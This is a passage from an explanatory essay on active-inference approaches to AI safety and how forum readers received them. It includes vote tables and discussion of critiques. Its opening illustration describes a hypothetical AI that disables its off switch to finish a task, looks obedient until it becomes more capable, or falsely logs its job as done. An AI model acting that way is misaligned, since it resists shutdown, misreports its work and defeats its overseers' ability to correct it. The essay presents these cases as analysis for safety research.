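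When the preference for following instructions is 0.9, the AI switches from complying to resisting once its preference for a finished job passes about 0.94. So Wen's prediction holds if the agent's firmest expectations include people's corrections being carried out, and Leventov's holds if they are about something else. The drive to reduce surprise is the same in every row. In Wen's design, people would have to compare the two preferences by reading sentences, and an instruction that doesn't look extreme, such as to finish with "95% confidence", could make the AI resist.

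Whether the AI resists also depends on its capability. Suppose the AI in the second row believes that disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing only to 0.2. Disabling the switch then scores 7.33 and complying scores 6.00, so it complies. Its makers would find it obedient if they tested it at this stage, but the same preferences would lead it to resist once it became better at disabling the switch.

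If the AI's preference is about what it sees in its log, and not about the parcels, the AI in the second row has a third way to reduce surprise. It could mark the job as finished and then shut down, a plan that scores 0.11, the best so far. Filan raised a similar problem by asking Kulveit why someone who predicts holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of their hand holding one. Kulveit answered that a static picture wouldn't fit the rest of the person's model, but that a convincing illusion can work, as in experiments where people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own.

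### Language models with an open loop

Nobody writes numbers like these into a language model, which learns by predicting text. Many Alignment Forum readers thought of such models as simulators, which imitate the processes that produced their training text and have no aims of their own. Kulveit told Filan he was worried that some people were starting to base safety ideas on this view.

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, argue that a simulator is an active inference agent with a broken feedback loop. It perceives the world through its training text and acts on the world when people publish what it writes, carry out its plans or learn ideas from it. But developers train new models only occasionally, on old text, so a model hardly ever learns from the results of its own actions.

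They expected developers to close this loop, because a model that keeps learning adapts faster to new information. They also made two predictions, which they labelled speculative. Models would become more aware of themselves as they saw the effects of their actions. They would also increasingly change the world to match their beliefs, without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. In their example, a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces it.

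The strength of this loop depends heavily on how much of the training text models write. Suppose, for illustration, that people use a certain explanation half the time, and each model uses it ten percentage points more often than its training text does. If models write a quarter of the next training text, the explanation's share of the text rises over successive generations from 50 per cent and levels off at about 53 per cent. If they write three quarters, it levels off at 80 per cent. This happens without any model planning it, and the effect would be stronger if people also began using the explanation more often.

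Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, developed the argument later that year. They listed three ways for the loop to close, from loosest to tightest:

1. Text that a model wrote ends up in the training data of its successors.
2. Developers fine-tune new versions on users' conversations with the old ones.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

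They predicted that closing the loop would produce a drive to change the world even if nobody tried to make the models more like agents. To illustrate their prediction about self-awareness, they described a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would be quicker. In their view, a model that only reads can use only the first method.

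They used the same picture to explain why models make things up. Training text is like overheard conversations that switch every few minutes between years, speakers and real or imaginary worlds, so little in it teaches a model to treat the actual present as special. The model's own words also become part of its input, so once it has invented an expert, it processes what it wrote about that expert like any other text.

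### What readers made of the loop

Janus, who wrote the original *Simulators* post, agreed with the translation into active inference but wondered where an agent's goals would come from. Animals seem to have an optimism bias: they predict good futures for themselves and then act to bring them about. A predictor without this bias would presumably act to make the world more predictable, which isn't what people want from it. Janus suggested giving the model a bias towards believing that everything will turn out well by our true values and then closing the loop, but added that this would still require solving the whole alignment problem.

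This worry applies more to language models than to agents designed with active inference. A designed agent tries to make outcomes match its preferences. If it has no preference between two outcomes, it would rather leave open which one happens than guarantee either. A predictor trained only to reduce its errors has no such tendency.

Kulveit replied that an aligned agent would probably need fixed priors that the person it is helping will be pleased with the results. This is close to the second preference in the parcel example, and it too must be firm enough to outweigh the others.

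Another reader objected that the loop was already closed, because a model both reads and writes its context window, the text it can currently take into account. For example, it can ask a user a question to get the answer it expects. Filan made much the same point a year later. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes while the model is running, but said that this doesn't feed into its training, so it is more like short-term memory. He guessed that it would be hard for a model that learned mainly by reading to acquire a deep understanding of cause and effect later.

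The post had 94 points by April 2025, compared with 12 for Leventov's and 21 for Hallgren's, according to LessWrong's reference page *Free Energy Principle*. A reader who nominated the post for the site's annual review wrote that its content seemed obvious in hindsight but had not been obvious at the time.

### The tool-using agents of 2026

The agents of 2026 routinely close the loop within a task. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, often for hours. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on such tasks, so the models' actions affect what they observe during training too. This answers part of Kulveit's reply to Filan. Kulveit and colleagues had classed such training as a minimal version of the loop, because a model's actions after release still don't update it. Of their three routes, the first two are in use to some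 extent, but continuous learning from live use is not yet normal practice.

They were right that commercial pressure would lead developers to make models act more independently. Their more striking prediction was that a drive to change the world would arise from prediction alone. This is hard to test because developers have made today's agents more independent by deliberately rewarding them for completing tasks. If such an agent works around an obstacle, the reward explains it at least as well as active inference does.

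The evidence on self-awareness is mixed. Kulveit told Filan that models trained on internet text would tend to guess they were ChatGPT, because so much of that text is about ChatGPT, and that many models did seem confused about this. LessWrong posts in March and July 2026 still reported that some models don't identify with their official names. In these cases, the slow loop through published text seems to have taught models about a different model instead of themselves.

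In the last stages of training, developers teach a language model to predict what a helpful assistant would say, which gives it something like prior preferences. Filan doubted that these preferences go deep, because people can undo the safety training of very large models for less than a hundred dollars. In the parcel example, someone who could do that could lower the AI's preference for following instructions from 0.999 to 0.9, and the AI would then disable the switch instead of shutting down when told to.

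## How much attention did the proposals get?

Leventov wrote *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* in July 2022 mainly to make alignment researchers more aware of active inference, which he said the forum seldom mentioned. Points and comments are a rough measure of how much attention those researchers then gave to proposals built on it.

### Plans, analyses and criticism

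Six LessWrong posts draw on active inference or the Gaia Network to propose ways to make AI safer. They are the two Gaia Network posts, the argument for aligning models before goals, the design that trains an H-JEPA agent on an exemplary actor, the translation post, and "Differential knowledge interconnection" (October 2024), which recommends several parts of the Gaia Network separately. Leventov wrote all six, two of them with Kaufmann.

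Ten other posts use the theory to analyse AI or the alignment problem without proposing a plan. Five were mentioned earlier: *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Hallgren's post on power, Filan's interview with Kulveit, Manheim's post on cooperation and Leventov's post of July 2022. Four more by Leventov, from the winter of 2022–23, are included on the basis of their titles and LessWrong's "Free Energy Principle" tag. They concern the philosophy of language models' minds, the study of AI safety, successive generations of language models, and the properties of current AI.

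The oldest of the ten is Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). Kulveit guesses that a human mind contains many subsystems, each of which predicts a desirable level of something, such as hunger or social status, and prompts action when the prediction fails. Beliefs and motives are hard to separate in such a mind. A person whose mind strongly predicts failure may act in ways that cause it, so an AI that inferred the person's values from those actions would learn the wrong ones. Kulveit ends with research questions, which he says he trusts more than the model of the mind that led to them. One reader agreed with the broad outline but thought most of the problems could be described just as well without predictive processing, the account of the brain that active inference extends.

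Two alignment researchers wrote posts criticising the theory. In "Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle" (March 2023), Byrnes explains why he doesn't find it useful. In November 2023, Abram Demski argued that an agent's boundary is not a Markov blanket, which challenges one component of the theory.

For comparison, the table includes seven posts on plans that don't rest on active inference, all from the forums' page on the Open Agency Architecture. They are Dalrymple's plan, a long explanation of it by other writers, his list of AI safety problems and proposed solutions, Drexler's open agency model, a post on Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA, and two posts on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

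The scores come from the latest copies of four pages: *Free Energy Principle* and Leventov's list of posts (both March 2026), LessWrong's *Predictive Processing* (October 2026), and the Open Agency page by Chipmonk and colleagues (September 2025).

| Group | Post | Points | Comments | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans using active inference | AI alignment as a translation problem (2024) | 23 | 2 | Oct 2026 |
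| | Gaia Network (2023) | 22 | 8 | Mar 2026 |
| | Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology… (2023) | 20 | 2 | Mar 2026 |
| | Aligning an H-JEPA agent… "exemplary actor" (2023) | 12 | 10 | Mar 2026 |
| | Differential knowledge interconnection (2024) | 6 | 0 | Mar 2026 |
| | Gaia Network primer (2024) | 3 | 2 | Mar 2026 |
| Analyses using the theory | Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs (2023) | 114 | 9 | Oct 2026 |
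| | Multi-agent predictive minds (2018) | 63 | 18 | Oct 2026 |
| | Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds (2023) | 52 | 8 | Mar 2026 |
| | A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research (2023) | 46 | 4 | Mar 2026 |
| | How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan… (2022) | 39 | 16 | Mar 2026 |
| | Properties of current AIs… (2022) | 33 | 3 | Mar 2026 |
| | Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy (2023) | 21 | 10 | Mar 2026 |
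| | Filan's interview with Kulveit (2024) | 20 | 0 | Oct 2026 |
| | Active Inference as… instrumental convergence (2022) | 12 | 2 | Mar 2026 |
| | Grounded Ghosts in the Machine (2025) | 9 | 0 | Mar 2026 |
| Criticism | Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle (2023) | 155 | 55 | Mar 2026 |
| | Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets (2023) | 82 | 11 | Mar 2026 |
| Plans without active inference | Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment (2023) | 169 | 40 | Sep 2025 |
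| | A list of core AI safety problems… (2023) | 165 | 29 | Sep 2025 |
| | The Open Agency Model (2023) | 114 | 19 | Sep 2025 |
| | An Open Agency Architecture… (2022) | 80 | 22 | Sep 2025 |
| | Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture (2024) | 69 | 17 | Sep 2025 |
| | Towards Guaranteed Safe AI (2024) | 67 | 10 | Sep 2025 |
| | Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects (2024) | 54 | 44 | Sep 2025 |

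Plans that use active inference have a median of 16 points and 2 comments. Analyses have a median of 36 points and 6 comments, and plans without active inference have a median of 80 points and 22 comments. The median for critical posts is 118.5 points and 33 comments, but there are only two of them.

These groups are very small, and deciding which post belongs in which group takes judgement. If Manheim's post counted as a plan, the plans' median would fall to 12 and the analyses' would rise to 39. Demski's post concerns one concept, so the evidence that criticism did well comes mostly from Byrnes. The gap between the two sets of plans is more reliable, since the highest-scoring plan using active inference got 23 and the lowest-scoring plan without it got 54. But the seven comparison posts belong to one well-known family of plans, so their scores are typical of successful plans, not average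 ones.

"LOVE in a simbox is all you need", Jacob Cannell's 2022 plan for testing AI in simulated worlds, is harder to classify. It had 67 points and 73 comments in March 2026. It has the free energy tag, but this is weak evidence that it is based on the theory, because "AI 2027", a widely read forecast about superintelligence, has the same tag. Adding Cannell's post to the plans that use active inference would raise their median only to 20.

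### An ordinary score

The 52 posts on the March 2026 copy of LessWrong's *Free Energy Principle* tag page have a median of 21.5 points and 7 comments. The first Gaia Network post, with 22 points and 8 comments, was therefore typical for the tag, though not necessarily for LessWrong as a whole. The posts range from "AI 2027", with 661 points, to several speculative pieces that nobody seems to have voted on. Authors often apply the tag to their own work, as Kaufmann did with the primer and Filan with his interview.

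Leventov's other posts are a better baseline for his plans. The March 2026 copy of his page lists his 20 latest LessWrong posts, from June 2023 to June 2025. Four are plans in the table, and the other sixteen have a median score of 16.5 points. His plans did about as well as his other posts from that period.

His five earlier analyses in the table have a median of 39 points, compared with 16 for his six plans. Unlike the comparison with Dalrymple or Drexler, this one holds the author constant. But all five analyses came out between July 2022 and February 2023, before the first of the plans, so the drop may have as much to do with timing as with what he proposed.

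Posts with similar points sometimes drew very different numbers of comments. Leventov's post arguing that AI romantic partners will harm society had only 26 points, about as many as the Gaia Network post, but it drew 76 comments. The Gaia Network post drew eight, largely an exchange between Byrnes and the two people who wrote it, so fewer than eight outside readers commented.

### The Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum

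Some LessWrong posts also appear on the Alignment Forum, which scores them separately. The page by Chipmonk and colleagues marks these posts. Six of the seven comparison plans have the mark, but the Gaia Network does not.

In October 2025 the Alignment Forum had 16 posts under the free energy tag. At least 15 of them were something other than the plans in the table, according to *Free Energy Principle*. Six of the ten analyses were there:

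- *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, with 31 points and 4 comments;
- Leventov's critique of the philosophy of language models' minds, with 18;
- Kulveit's 2018 post, with 17;
- Leventov's multi-disciplinary view, with 16;
- Filan's interview, with 13;
- Leventov's post on instrumental convergence, with 3.

Only the first had any comments there. Demski's critical post had 39 points and 6 comments. Leventov was able to publish on the site, where he wrote three of the six analyses and a separate post on the exemplary actor.

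The proposals got even less attention on the Effective Altruism Forum. In February 2026, the two Gaia Network posts had 4 points each, and the translation post and "Differential knowledge interconnection" had 3 each. Leventov's 19 posts there had a median score of 4, and the most popular, again the one on AI romantic partners, had 16. A mirrored copy of the post by Kulveit and rosehadshar had 22 points, far fewer than the post had on LessWrong.

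The primer got little attention on either forum. It received 4 points and 4 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one of the comments was an automatic summary, and 3 points and 2 comments on LessWrong. The LessWrong copy was missing its footnotes and directed readers to the other version, which may have lost it a few votes.

### Since April 2025

Few new posts about active inference and AI have appeared, and judging by their titles, none is a plan for making AI safe. In April 2025, Christopher King described how the free energy principle treats preferences about the future as evidence (10 points, 5 comments). In March 2026, someone shared an agent built on Anthropic's Opus model with simulated interoception, the sense of one's own body (1 point, no comments). A short June 2026 post about predictive processing and whether AI is conscious during training had 10 points and 1 comment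 on LessWrong in October. Leventov's "Personal agents" (June 2025), his most recent post as of March 2026, had 9 points and 1 comment on LessWrong and 3 points on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Only some of the posts kept getting attention. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the two Gaia Network posts, the post on goal alignment and the one on the exemplary actor gained no points or comments. In that time Byrnes's critique went from 147 to 155 points and from 49 to 55 comments. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* had 94 points in April 2025, 96 in March 2026 and 114 by October 2026, more than three years after it appeared.

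The score of Kulveit's 2018 post has barely changed, but about twenty later posts and comments link to it, including "Hierarchical Agency" (November 2024), which had 123 points, and a comment from April 2025. Links are arguably better evidence of influence than votes, because the person linking has to find the post useful enough to mention.

### What the scores leave out

Scores don't show who read a post or what they did with it. For example, an engineer without an account who used an idea from the Gaia Network would leave no trace on the forum.

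The scores also favour posts with wide appeal. *Niche vs broad appeal posts*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the few readers who find a niche post extremely useful can each give it at most one strong vote. Such a post also drops off the front page quickly, sometimes before the people who need it have seen it. A detailed design for a network of probabilistic models is at risk of this, although the comparison plans are also difficult to read.

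Voting has also changed over the years. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* found that the average post score on the Effective Altruism Forum rose steadily and then levelled off. *Revisiting the karma system* attributes part of such a rise to a larger number of potential voters, which it treats as a kind of inflation. A comment under *History of LessWrong*, a set of graphs of the site's activity, attributes a shift in LessWrong scores to heavier average votes and to changes in how authors upvote their own posts. Kulveit's 63 points from 2018 are therefore hard to compare with recent scores. The two sets of plans are safer to compare with each other because they all date from 2022 to 2024.

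The effect of an author's standing on scores is the hardest to separate out. Leventov had earned 1,449 points on LessWrong by March 2026 and 155 on the Effective Altruism Forum by that February, so he wasn't new to either, but Dalrymple and Drexler were much better known. But being well known doesn't guarantee a high score. Byrnes's other posts on predictive theories of the brain range from 22 points, for one on motor control, to 157, for his own account of how the brain computes. His critique of the free energy principle scored almost as high as the top post in that range.

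## Why did most of the proposals draw so little response?

Several things could explain the plans' low scores. The most obvious is that readers distrusted the free energy principle, since Byrnes's critique of it has nearly seven times as many points as any plan that uses it. The plans were also hard to read and often unfinished, they started from different fears, one person wrote nearly all of them, and they competed with better-known proposals. The most useful evidence comes from posts that had only one of these problems.

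### Distrust of the theory

*Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) is about neuroscience and doesn't discuss any of the proposals. Byrnes accepts that parts of the brain predict sensory input and learn from their errors, but he objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the circuit that regulates heart rate. Several of his objections also apply to designing AI.

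He argues that the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, so it can't predict what a particular self-maintaining thing will do. When someone says the principle implies some behaviour, he suggests looking for a very simple self-maintaining thing that doesn't behave that way. An organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have no use for a model of them, so the principle can't imply that every organism learns one. The same test works on safety claims. One version of the parcel-sorting AI disabled its off switch while minimising expected free energy, so minimising free energy doesn't imply accepting correction.

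Byrnes also thinks the theory makes simple systems harder to understand. In its terms, a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater, which comes on only when both call for heat. If they are set to 18 and 21 degrees, an engineer can see that the heater will follow the lower setting, because the 18-degree thermostat is off above that temperature. Someone who starts from the system's "prediction" has to work all this out before knowing what the prediction is. Byrnes makes the same point about a lizard whose brain literally runs a reinforcement learning algorithm. The point usually applies to AI developers too, since they already know which algorithm they are running.

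The most important objection for safety is that wanting something is different from expecting it. In a comment, Byrnes says he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash. He thinks an AI avoids wishful thinking by keeping beliefs and desires separate and updating them in different ways. When a prediction fails, we can observe what the right prediction would have been, but we can't observe what the right action would have been. Active inference puts beliefs and desires in one framework. Byrnes added this objection to the post only in December 2024, after all six plans had appeared, so that addition can't explain how readers first received them.

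Leventov responded on 3 March 2023, the day after Byrnes posted, with *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He argues that nobody knows whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be a reinforcement learner, a system like LeCun's or a swarm, so alignment researchers need concepts that apply to all of them. He also distinguishes the principle from active inference, which adds the assumptions that the agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. He considers active inference inspired by the principle but not derived from it.

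This is a good answer if active inference is a blueprint, because a machine either runs that calculation or it doesn't. It works less well if active inference describes agents in general. In the comments under Byrnes's post, Leventov agreed that calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful but maintained that it is mathematically correct. If a thermostat and a superintelligence both qualify, knowing that a system qualifies is little help in judging whether it is safe.

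Leventov also conceded a point in his reply that may have hurt his case more than Byrnes did. He wrote that active inference in its current form was "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. To invent an example where this fails, suppose that whenever you ask an agent any two of three yes-or-no questions, it answers yes to one and no to the other. No fixed set of three answers could produce this, since at least two of the three would have to match. Leventov thinks most thinking systems have beliefs that conflict in some such way. He compared active inference to Newton's mechanics, which physicists still use although better theories have replaced it. But Newton's mechanics had a long list of successes, while active inference had few in AI.

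These objections are most damaging to Leventov's argument for aligning models before goals, which relies on active inference as a description of any agent. The designs by Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors use active inference as a blueprint, so the objection that the principle is true by definition mostly doesn't apply to them, but the one about wanting and expecting does. The objections matter little for the Gaia Network, which hardly needs the theory.

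### A safer agent, proposed in the comments

One defender of the theory, whom a later reader identifies as Jeff Beck, offered Byrnes a design for a safer AI. A reinforcement learner told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Under the proposed design, developers would instead start from a record of how often people take each action and how often each outcome follows, and train one agent to reproduce these frequencies. They would then train a second agent to bring about somewhat better outcomes while taking each kind of action as often as people do.

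Suppose a bank's staff approve 60 of every 100 loan applications, and 6 of those borrowers fail to repay. The first agent would learn to match both figures. The second might have to reduce the failures to 3 while still approving 60 applications, so it would have to get better at choosing borrowers rather than refuse everybody. Beck acknowledged that some combinations of actions and outcomes may be impossible to reach, and suggested moving towards the target in small steps.

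Byrnes replied that many important human actions, such as deciding what to think about, leave no trace to copy. It's also hard to tell a deliberate movement from an accidental one. And people would want an AGI to produce new things, such as inventions, for which there are no past frequencies to match. The design therefore suits routine decisions like loans, where drastic action is least likely anyway. Byrnes also said he could picture the source code of an AGI based on reinforcement learning, but for one based on active inference he could get no further than "something about generative models and probability distributions".

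### Why distrust isn't enough

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* has the theory's name in its title and appeared less than six weeks after Byrnes's critique. It became the most popular of the posts that use the theory to analyse AI. Readers also liked work that used only one part of the theory. Andrew Critch's October 2022 post, which defines the boundaries between agents as a kind of Markov blanket, had 90 points and 20 comments in the April 2025 copy of *Free Energy Principle*.

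Titles also matter, because many people decide from them whether to read on. The full title of the first Gaia Network post includes the phrase "a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture", a reference to Dalrymple's well-liked plan. Neither that title nor the translation post's mentions active inference. Someone who avoided anything about free energy would have had no reason to skip these two posts based on their titles.

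Readers may have welcomed the analyses more than the plans because the analyses require them to accept less of the theory. Kulveit and Hadshar's argument that a language model's output ends up in later training data makes sense even to someone who doubts everything else in active inference, while the argument for aligning models before goals depends on active inference. This difference doesn't explain the Gaia Network's low score.

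### Difficult writing

Complaints about how proponents explain the theory are older than any of the proposals. In *The lure of free energy* (2013), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz called the theory exciting but wrote that Friston "isn't very good at explaining what exactly the theory says". Kulveit, who is sympathetic to the theory, told Filan that many of the original papers present it in a "sort of horrible" way and recommended a later textbook instead. He also called "fixed prior" a very unfortunate term.

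Unclear writing can also make readers doubt that the writer is right. Leventov's reply cites a paper that uses active inference to explain how neurons in a dish apparently learned to play the video game Pong. A reader noticed from the results that the neurons returned the ball about once per rally, with a paddle that seemed to cover almost half the screen. A paddle covering exactly half and moving at random would return the ball half the time, which also averages one return per rally. Leventov answered that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and had trusted its results. The reader, who didn't know enough neuroscience to judge the explanation, chose to trust Byrnes because Byrnes writes clearly and the active inference literature seemed incomprehensible.

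The plans also took effort to read. LessWrong estimates 31 minutes for the two Gaia Network posts together, but Covarrubias spent about two hours on them. One reader of Leventov's *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* (February 2023) was already interested in the subject but still "nearly bounced off" and asked for a version a fifth as long.

Difficulty probably wasn't the main cause, though, because the shorter and clearer plans did no better. By LessWrong's estimate, the post on goal alignment takes two minutes to read and the translation post takes three, but they scored about the same as the first Gaia Network post, which takes 16. The *Gaia Network* primer contains the worked examples that Byrnes had asked for, and it had the lowest score of all the plans. Leventov's 26-minute multi-disciplinary post, which lists dozens of theories, got more points than any of them.

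The primer may have come too late, since it appeared four weeks after the first post and readers who had given up were unlikely to come back. Its most detailed examples are about farming and explain how the network would work. Forum readers mainly wanted to know how the network would stop a dangerous AI, and the primer has no comparably detailed example of that.

### Different fears

The proposals may have drawn little response because many forum readers worry about a single, very capable AI that hides its intentions, whereas most of them describe many agents that exchange beliefs. This explanation is an inference from what people wrote elsewhere, since no critic of the Gaia Network, the H-JEPA design or the translation post gave it as a reason for losing interest.

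In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch sorts scenarios by whether they involve one or many people and one or many AI systems. He argues that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum wrongly treat aligning an AI as almost the same as preventing AI from destroying humanity. A reader who sees the problem as aligning one system with its makers would have little use for a proposal about how a whole economy shares its models.

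In his multi-disciplinary post, Leventov guessed that the first superintelligence would be a "normal" general intelligence, though he recognised that this was far from certain. He therefore thought researchers should study how general intelligences, including people, align with one another. He also wrote that alignment methods could be dangerous unless they were part of a deliberate design for a whole civilisation's intelligence. Few readers were working on anything of that kind.

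But posts about many agents could do well. Drexler's open agency model, which divides the work of a powerful AI among separate systems, scored far higher than any plan based on active inference. It also addresses the usual fear, because no single system both makes the plans and carries them out. In the Gaia Network, protection against a deceptive AI depended on trust models and defences against collusion that nobody had finished. So any mismatch was probably more about deception than the number of agents.

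### Unfinished plans and better-placed rivals

The Gaia Network posts left many answers to a longer paper, and important parts of the design didn't exist, so a reader could reasonably have waited for both. But forum readers don't usually require a working system before they upvote an idea. Dalrymple's plan was also far from finished, and Covarrubias thought it was less specific than the Gaia Network. Kulveit and Hadshar described their own main predictions as speculative.

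The theory was also unfinished. Kulveit told Filan that it reminded him of physics in the 1920s, when people were still developing quantum mechanics and nobody was sure which versions were equivalent. He didn't think this was strong evidence against active inference, but an unfinished theory does give engineers a reason to wait before building with it. A later reader of Byrnes's critique was also cautious because advanced AI might arrive too soon for formal theories to help make it safe. That concern would apply at least as strongly to Dalrymple's plan, the most formal of all.

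Unfinished work may better explain why interest in the plans didn't last. People return to a proposal when there is something new to test, and the Gaia Network posts had stopped gaining points.

The rival plans later had institutions behind them, at ARIA and LawZero, but this can't fully explain their popularity, since LawZero dates from 2025 and Dalrymple's plan had attracted attention on LessWrong well before then. It also helped that readers could follow these plans without learning what free energy is. An attempt to benefit from Dalrymple's popularity by offering the Gaia Network as a route to his plan didn't work. Neither did a November 2023 post in which Leventov recommended the open agency model as an answer to a problem in AI regulation. The post had 22 points in the March 2026 copy of Leventov's list of posts.

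### One author, many posts

That post had the same number of points as the first Gaia Network post, even though nothing in its title ties it to active inference and it recommends an idea that had been popular when Drexler wrote about it. This suggests that readers were responding partly to the author, or to how he wrote, whatever the subject.

Leventov also published 12 posts on LessWrong between 6 December 2023 and 6 February 2024, two of them with Kaufmann. The primer appeared on the same day as his post "Worrisome misunderstanding of the core issues with AI transition", which had 5 points and 2 comments. His regular readers had to choose among several proposals a month on subjects from farming to online comment sections, and newcomers couldn't easily tell which he considered most important.

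His name alone didn't put readers off. Two of his earlier posts, a critique of recent philosophy about language models' minds and a multi-disciplinary post, both from early 2023, each had at least twice as many points as any of his plans. Some posts by other people that used active inference also did poorly, such as Hallgren's on power-seeking and Manheim's on cooperation.

Leventov's scores fell after February 2023, even on posts unrelated to the theory, such as the one on the open agency model. Byrnes's critique in March may have caused this by making readers trust him less on everything. Or something else may have changed, such as how often he posted or what he wrote about.

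### Leventov's own explanation

Leventov's multi-disciplinary post explains why he thought the forums were badly prepared for this kind of work, though it came out before all six plans and so can't describe how readers received them. He complained that alignment researchers invent their own theories of intelligence in relative isolation, and he wanted them to work more like the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where specialists in different fields study the same problems together. LessWrong had no tag for control theory, and he estimated that fewer than ten people in AI safety, and possibly none, had a deep understanding of the latest theories in most of the relevant disciplines.

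He also chose an established theory for practical reasons. A theory with many researchers outside AI safety will keep developing without help from the forums, and arguments based on it may be more convincing to leading AI scientists. He expected its shared vocabulary to make specialised work easier to understand and to attract cognitive scientists and physicists.

Kulveit partly agrees. He told Filan that alignment writers had reinvented much of active inference under other names. If so, the forums were more hostile to the theory's vocabulary than to its ideas, and readers had less reason to learn that vocabulary because they already had words for many of the same ideas.

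Byrnes, the theory's best-known critic, had read five books on it, along with papers and blog posts, and had asked proponents to explain it to him, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain his response. Beck, who knew the theory well and defended it, agreed that its presentation was a big problem and that it seemed to add very little to reinforcement learning. He thought its purpose was to explain how minds arise from matter rather than to design better agents, which is a good reason for people on an AI safety forum to read other work instead.

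Leventov's two-part series, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety*, got much the same response on the Alignment Forum as the plans did. The first part drew no comments, and the second, which argued for using several theories at once, drew one.

### Was it reasonable to ignore the plans?

The first Gaia Network post got a typical score for a LessWrong post about free energy, so much of the low response needs no special explanation. The much better reception of plans like Dalrymple's does need one. The best-supported reasons are difficult writing and doubts about whether the proposals would ever work, because readers gave those reasons themselves. Distrust of the theory is just as well documented, but it can't be the main cause, because readers welcomed Kulveit's work. A mismatch between the dangers the proposals address and those readers fear is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

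The effect of authorship is the hardest to separate from the other factors because Leventov wrote all six plans. Their scores can't show whether readers disliked the theory, this kind of plan or his way of presenting it. A plan based on active inference by another well-known forum writer would help, but the posts don't include one.

A reader in early 2024 had reason to be sceptical of these proposals and could reasonably have spent their time on other work. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) had found problems in the principle's original formulation, as well as differences from newer versions that proponents hadn't acknowledged. Leventov replied to this sort of criticism by saying that the theory had changed so much in the past year that it might be unfair to judge it on older work. That may be true, but it meant readers had to learn a new version before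 they could evaluate it. The plans' main advocate had himself called the theory doomed in its current form, and none of the plans had evidence that it made any AI safer.

It was less reasonable that nobody checked the parts that didn't depend on the theory. Anyone who knew basic statistics could have found the Gaia Network's double counting with a few lines of arithmetic, but neither Byrnes nor Covarrubias raised it. Readers also didn't need to know about free energy to judge whether the exemplary actor's textbooks would reveal a bad plan, but Leventov's separate post about the exemplary actor drew no comments on the Alignment Forum.
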